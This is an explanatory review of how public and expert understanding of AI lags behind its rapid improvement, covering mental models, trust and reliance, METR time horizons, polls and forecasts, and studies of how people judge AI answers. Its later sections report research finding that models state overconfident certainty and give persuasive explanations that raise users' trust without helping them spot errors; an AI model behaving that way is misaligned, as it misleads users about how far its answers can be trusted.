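# How people's understanding of AI lags behind its development

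## The gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude change every few months, as developers release new models and retire old ones. The text box stays the same, but the system behind it has different strengths and weaknesses. Users discover these differences gradually, and some never do. This leaves a gap between what the systems can do and what people think they can do, which matters whenever someone has to decide whether to believe an AI's answer, give it a task or supervise its work.

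Older tools rarely posed this problem. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) points out in its guidebook for product designers that a hammer bought today will still be the same hammer tomorrow. But someone who learned what a chatbot could do in early 2025 has a good deal to revise, and people revise their understanding more slowly than developers release new systems. When a system is improving, this lag leads people to underestimate it, whereas much of the worry about AI is about people who overestimate it.

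### Mental models, trust and reliance

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, take the idea from the psychologists Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small scale models" of the world, and Philip Johnson-Laird. Google PAIR gives the example of an app that offers "automatic photo tagging". A new user pictures a person going through the album, so expects the app to find a friend in every shot. The app finds her face but misses the pictures that show her from the back, in which a human friend would still recognize her.

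The preprint *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* argues that people base their expectations of AI on machines that do the same thing every time and on human colleagues. Neither set of expectations fits a system whose limits are uneven and changing. This unevenness is called *jagged capability*, meaning that an AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that people consider similar.

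Mental models also resist correction. Holstein and Satzger describe how people filter new information through the model they already hold, which can help them absorb it or dismiss it. They criticize their field for mostly treating the human decision-maker as someone who receives recommendations and does not change. They propose that a person working with an AI needs mental models of the subject matter, of how the AI processes information, and of where the person and the AI are each stronger. They have not tested this conceptual framework. If the framework is right, a new AI release undermines the third model most, since the subject matter does not change.

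Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely, which makes their results harder to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 empirical studies from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München, describes the term's use as conceptually fragmented and methodologically diverse. A person may predict an AI's mistakes well without knowing how it works, or explain how it works correctly and still predict badly, so a study of people's explanations may not agree with a study of their predictions. Prediction is the relevant measure of whether people are keeping up with AI.

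*Trust* is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects the AI to be right or to act as people intend. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the AI's output or handing it a task. Either can easily occur without the other. A clerk with forty files to clear by five o'clock may accept suggestions she doubts, and a novelist may think a chatbot writes excellent prose but never use it for a chapter.

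People can rely on AI too much or too little. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong output, or delegating a task one would do better alone. *Underreliance* means rejecting correct output, or not using an AI where it would help. The distinction comes from research on older kinds of automation, such as autopilots and alarms. *Humans and Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, 1997) calls relying on automation too much *misuse* and neglecting it *disuse*, as when operators switch off an alarm after too many false alarms. According to *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004), trusting a system more than its abilities warrant tends to lead to misuse, and trusting it less tends to lead to disuse.

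Holstein and Satzger define appropriate reliance as much current work does, as following correct advice and trusting one's own expertise when the advice is flawed. This standard is severe because people don't know whether the advice is correct when they decide whether to follow it. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100, and checking an answer is more trouble than the occasional error. A user who knows both facts will accept every answer. She will then count as overreliant in the five cases where the AI is wrong, even though her beliefs about it are accurate. Overreliance is therefore weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems.

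*Miscalibration* is any mismatch between how reliable a person thinks an AI is and how reliable it is. One cause is *lag*, an error that arises because the system has changed and the person's belief about it has not. A rough test is whether the belief would have been correct about an earlier version. Someone who thinks chatbots cannot do arithmetic is lagging, since early ones often could not. The belief that a confident tone guarantees a correct answer must have another cause, because it was not true of any version. Lag also differs from what OpenAI calls *capability overhang*, the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, since a person can know what a tool does and still not use it.

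Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) make the case in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* for treating this gap as a safety problem as well as a matter of product design. Alignment usually means making AI systems act on human goals and values. After reviewing more than 400 papers on alignment, they argue that it should also include helping people adapt their thinking, behaviour and institutions to AI. They found little research on long-term interaction or mutual understanding between people and AI. Their argument is persuasive because a system that does what its developers intended can still cause harm if its user misjudges it.

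One objection to "aligning humans with AI" is that it makes people adapt to the machine and shifts work from developers to users. Holstein and Satzger partly answer this by warning that a decision-maker's mental models should not converge on the AI's over time, because that would produce overreliance. Users should update their understanding of where the AI succeeds and fails as it changes, but still form their own judgement about the matter at hand.

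### How fast the systems change

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the *time horizon* of *agents*, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, that the agent can complete with a given probability, usually one half.

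METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, *t*. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve gives the probability of success as

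p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and says nothing about how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since quickened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

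At the older rate of doubling every seven months, a year-old impression that was accurate when formed is now too low by a factor of 2^(12/7), or a little over three. At the current rate of doubling every 3.6 months, it is too low by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any particular model's horizon. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility that remains untested.

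Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. The recent doublings all lie above 30 minutes, so they were harder than those between 2 and 30 minutes.

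An AI with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do any 8-hour job. METR's tasks are tidy, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people it times are closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. The horizon also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who tried one of the tasks it always failed would conclude that it was useless for work of that length, and trying again would seem to confirm this.

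OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for the company's own research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, or a little over three percentage points a month. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but 25% of the work of writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who had only seen agents monitor training runs could therefore badly overestimate their ability to write this code, even if the researcher's knowledge was up to date.

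### What lag alone would produce

A simple model helps to separate lag from the other causes of miscalibration. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of how real people learn. Take an AI's success rate on one kind of task, in percentage points, and subtract what a user believes that rate to be. The result is the gap, and a positive gap means that the user underestimates the AI. Each month the user closes a fraction *k* of the gap, and then the developer's improvements add *g* points:

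next month's gap = (1 − k) × this month's gap + g

The gap stops changing when the part the user closes equals the part the developer adds, which happens at *g/k*. Let *g* be 4 points a month, near the rate in OpenAI's figures. A user who closes half the gap each month ends up 8 points behind, and one who closes a quarter ends up 16 points behind. Starting from an accurate belief, they get there like this:

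| Months elapsed | Gap if k = 0.5 | Gap if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 15.5 |

Both users keep learning after the gap has settled. Each raises her estimate by 4 points a month, but the system improves by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. If the developer doubles the pace of improvement, the gap doubles, even though the user learns as well as before. Studies of repeated use suggest that people revise their estimates slowly, which in these terms means a small *k* and a wide gap.

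The gap is also always positive in the long run, so lag behind an improving system cannot sustain overtrust. If advertising has persuaded the slower user that the AI is 20 points better than it is, her gap starts at −20 and moves to −11, then about −4, then just above zero, so she is underestimating the AI by the third month. Even someone who never revises a belief eventually underestimates the AI, because a system that gains 4 points a month catches up with a 20-point exaggeration in five months.

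People who follow AI professionally also underestimate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor and had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecaster did not take it literally but still concluded that their earlier forecast was too low. They had misjudged the speed of progress rather than relied on an outdated impression of an older model.

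The rule depends on systems improving. When a developer's update makes a system worse at some task, *g* is negative for that task, and a user who has not noticed will trust the system too much. If the system has not become worse, overtrust must have another cause. Google PAIR lists some possible causes, such as marketing that promises "AI magic" and products that talk like a person, which leads users to assume the products have a person's other abilities.

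Unlike a single exaggerated advertisement, such influences act every time the person uses the system. In the model, they pull the user's belief towards a level *b* points above the truth, and the gap then settles at *g/k − b*. With *g* at 4 and *b* at 12, the slower user still underestimates the AI by 4 points because their lag outweighs the bias, while the faster user overestimates it by 4. If what people learn from is misleading, helping them learn faster would move them from trusting the AI too little to trusting it too much.

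## What people believe about how AI works and how fast it improves

Many people use chatbots without knowing how they produce their answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the raw data, gives the four options and the share of people who chose each:

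| What the AI is doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

A chatbot runs on a language model, which generates its reply piece by piece, each time adding a plausible continuation of the text so far.

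The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not answer "not sure". Their choices were clearly not random, since seven times as many people chose the database as chose the hidden human. But the 28% who answered correctly are within the poll's 3.2-point margin of error of the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the 45% who chose the database were probably guessing too, and may have no settled belief that AI uses one. Pew Research Center (2023) did offer "not sure" as a fifth option in a quiz about everyday uses of AI. Only 30% of Americans got all six questions right, and 49% failed to identify spam filtering as a use of AI.

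Using chatbots does not seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users in the Searchlight poll, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. This makes sense, because a generated answer looks the same on screen as one the machine has looked up. When the pollsters asked how AI learns to write, 39% of all respondents knew that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did better on this question.

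About half of respondents (51%) knew that *hallucination* means an AI system making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Users did no better than non-users (49% against 52%). However, the question partly tests vocabulary, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may not know the word for this.

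Some of these beliefs are out of date. Older customer-service chatbots followed scripts, and programmers wrote the rules for many early AI systems. The belief that chatbots look up answers in a database was never true of language models, but it is closer to the truth now that many chatbots search the web before answering. Even after a search, the model writes the answer itself and can misreport what it found.

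*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. When asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3% named search engines. These are only first associations, so someone who named robots may still know what ChatGPT is. The share who said they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and was 48% in 2026. Only 18% of adults were very or extremely confident in their ability to use a chatbot, but about half of adults don't use one.

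### What mistakes these beliefs would cause

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database would expect to be told when a fact is missing, and would see little reason to check a precise date or a full citation. They would also expect the same question to get the same answer each time. The belief could also make them underuse the chatbot. They might never think to ask for comments on a letter they wrote that morning, because no database would contain any.

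Someone who believes a chatbot follows a script would type a keyword or two and give up if the first attempt failed, because rewording a question can't help if nobody wrote an answer to it. He might also assume that a shop had approved everything its chatbot said, including a promise of a refund. Someone who imagines a human writing the replies would expect common sense, and might leave out medical details that she wouldn't tell a stranger. People who associate AI with robots may not realize that a spam filter uses it.

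A user who thinks a chatbot has intentions could take a false answer for a lie, or a friendly tone for loyalty. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a small poll of 353 adults in September 2025, in which 47% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions. Some of the other 53% may be undecided.

These links between belief and behaviour are plausible, but none of these polls tested them. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that the database belief may lie behind many problems with AI misinformation, but it has no data on whether people who hold the belief trust AI more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. If both polls describe the same public, then even if that entire 21% held the database belief, more than half of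 the 45% who hold it (24 points) would not trust AI that much. The database belief is therefore not enough to produce general trust, although it could still affect how people treat a particular answer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% said they use AI for research.

Someone who correctly believes that a chatbot guesses the next word could still easily conclude, wrongly, that it will never do original mathematics. AI researchers know far more about how AI works, but in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, it had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the field, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

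### How fast people expect AI to improve

Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Most of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

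| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd 23% by the end of 2026, well above average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
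| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd judges them only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. But their boldest predictions have not yet been settled. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

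When asked to predict how the panel would describe the world in 2030, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" progress. Murphy and colleagues report this as a 23% chance of such progress by 2030, but a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this interpretation after readers objected, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

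The results of an earlier forecasting tournament agree with Todd's comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of these are about how well AI would do on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

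Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, but this treats the results as independent. Better language models helped with all of them, so they were closer to one big surprise than to four. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters made larger errors than experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

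Todd attributes his errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. This resembles lag, except that the outdated belief was about the speed of progress.

His other error was to add where he should have multiplied. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points in each period will forecast 10% after four periods, counting from the 2%. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%. (The doubling has to stop well before 100%, but by then the forecast is already far too low.)

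### Forecasters who were nearly right

Not everyone was far off. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, scored a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
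| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers the forecasts right or fairly close on every benchmark except Cybench. That is generous for OSWorld, where a later correction to the result widened the error to almost 13 points. Still, these forecasters correctly expected rapid progress, and on SWE-Bench Verified they overestimated it.

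The organisers recruited this unusual group mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They also had to forecast only a year ahead. A few weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the reference scores to include the 24% that OpenAI's o3 model had reached on FrontierMath, more than half of the way to the final result, which gave some forecasters a head start. Even so, in August 2025 Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was less than this group had forecast for the end of 2025.

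Following AI closely helped less in predicting its effects outside the benchmarks. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. About $6 billion of the $14 billion error came from outdated information. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

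Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only 0.07 among the public. This is only weak evidence that the public revises its beliefs about AI itself more slowly, because the ratings also depend on how panelists expect people to use and regulate AI.

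AI also came close to a forecast for the end of 2026 while that survey was still open. The institute asked how long a time horizon any AI would reach by then, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

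### Optimism and knowledge

In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. This gap does not show that the public understands AI less well, because the question is about whether the effects will be good. An illustrator who expects AI to draw better than she can by next year may be pessimistic because she has kept up with it. The two groups barely differ on some questions. For example, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

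Public optimism about AI also depends heavily on the subject. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% expected this for the economy and 5% for US-China relations. A low opinion of what AI can do would not by itself explain such large differences. It also does not fit easily with a report by The Next Web (2026) that about two-thirds of US adults think AI is advancing too quickly.

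The forecasts are better evidence that the public underestimates AI, because they can be checked against events. But they measure what people expect to change more than what people know about AI today. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists an estimate of the share of work currently done with AI before asking them to forecast the share for 2030. To find out whether people are keeping up, researchers would have to ask them what current systems can do, check the answers against tests of those systems, and ask again after new releases.

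## How people judge what an AI knows

Several experiments have compared what people think an AI can do with what it does, usually for one model at one time. They test how well people judge whether an answer is right and what else the AI could do, judgements that users make all the time. People are bad at both even when the AI stays the same, so lag cannot explain all their mistakes.

### Whether an answer is right

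A language model's internal calculations give some indication of whether its answer is correct. On a multiple-choice question, the model computes a probability for each of the letters A to D, and its *confidence* is the probability of the letter it chooses. Answers with higher confidence are more often right. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether confidence is high or low. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users lose by seeing only the text.

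The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions, along with an AI's answers and usually its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. Since the trivia questions had no lettered options, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

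Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence in an AI's answers and the model's own confidence the *calibration gap*. To measure it, they compare the two on *expected calibration error* (ECE). This sorts the answers into bands by confidence and takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It then averages the differences, giving more weight to bands that hold more answers:

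ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

where *n* is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total. They also report a *discrimination gap*, the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. For this they use the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

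Suppose a user rates her confidence in ten answers, of which five are right. She gives 90% to five answers, four of them right, and 60% to the other five, only one of them right. Her confidence is 10 points too high for the first group and 40 points too high for the second, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer is rated higher in 16 of the 25 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and the wrong answer is rated higher in 1. Counting each tie as half, her AUC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Someone who rated every answer at 50% would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, and those ratings wouldn't help them choose which answers to check.

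| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

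People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they saw. They were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap almost disappeared with GPT-4o mini, but this could be due to the trivia questions as much as the newer model.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A participant who had learned from experience to expect 85% would look overconfident by 22 points. Question selection can't fully explain the overconfidence, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full test (51%), and people still overestimated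 it. The discrimination gap is a more robust finding, because lowering all of a person's ratings by the same amount wouldn't change their order, and so wouldn't change the AUC.

In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% did not do reliably better either. Their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest.

### Length and wording

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version included only the statement of certainty.

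People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them find the errors. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. They did give much lower ratings when the model wrote that it was not sure.

The last column of the table estimates what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen each type of wording regardless of how confident the model was, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. No participant used a chatbot that always behaved this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an AUC of 0.649 and an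 ECE of 0.203, which is still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A user who can look things up would presumably benefit more from such wording.

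Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also produce text that fits it, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have made was right.

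### Newer models

The three models in these experiments are now very old. The closest tests on models from 2025 show whether people can spot wrong answers, but they do not measure the calibration gap.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, which the participants could follow but mostly not solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group. The last column follows from the accuracy figures for each group:

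| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% |

Overall, these groups judged between 54% and 60% of the answers correctly. When half the answers are wrong, the accuracy of yes-or-no judgements equals their AUC, so these figures can be compared directly with the AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found. People found DeepSeek R1's mistakes no easier to spot than GPT-3.5's, even though R1 is a much stronger model.

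Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't quite support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, which would make it informative. A fifth group, who saw arguments for and against each answer, had the same overall accuracy as the group who saw the full reasoning. But each group made only 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points between groups could easily be due to chance.

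Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to check GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch. They estimated that people caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The effect of length is doubtful because there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, and those questions may have differed in difficulty. The low overall rate is more informative, although people might do better or worse on errors that GPT-5 made by itself.

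People have some ability to tell when a model is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Participants were significantly more confident in the model's correct responses than in its wrong ones. The type of display did not significantly affect their confidence.

As models improve, this weak ability to spot errors becomes less useful. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a user accepts 76% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, the same rates as people who saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning. About 96% of the answers she accepts will be right, compared with 95% if she accepted everything, and she will have rejected almost a quarter of the right answers. (In practice she would probably accept a larger share of both from such an accurate model.) Her own impression of an answer is then far less useful than knowing how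 accurate the model usually is on that kind of question, and that accuracy changes with each release.

### Whether models now express their confidence accurately

Matching the wording to the model's confidence only helps if that confidence is accurate. Recent studies mostly ask models to state their confidence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues read it from the models' internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a difficult set of questions that include images, and found all eight overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap, with confidence about 10 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was almost 60 points.

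The pattern also varies between models in ways users could not guess. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on clinical questions, while a Mistral model was right about half the time and almost always claimed to be certain. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation and worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

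A user who has learned how seriously to take one model's "I'm 90% sure" may have to learn it again after an upgrade. Until then, the user will trust the new model's answers too much if it is less well calibrated.

### What else the AI can do

Users also have to guess how an AI will do on questions they have not asked it. Seeing an AI's explanations seems to make people more confident in these guesses but only slightly more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

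Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extrapolate from one of an AI's answers to another. They call the rule people follow the *human generalization function*. It maps a question and the AI's answer to the person's belief about whether the same AI would answer another question correctly.

Participants in one survey first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. For example, seeing a correct answer about a sitcom didn't affect what people expected in arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the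 survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples.

BERT's predictions on a separate set of 492 pairs had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the AI had answered the first question correctly. People therefore extrapolate in fairly regular ways that depend on what the questions are about. They are also more likely to change their belief after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% according to the fitted model. For example, seeing an AI get an easy question about colours wrong lowers people's confidence in its chemistry, while seeing it get the same question right raises that confidence only a little.

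### Why a more capable AI can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how people's assumptions about what an AI knows can make a better model less useful. One AI can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second AI solve a multivariable problem will naturally, but wrongly, assume that it can do single-variable calculus too.

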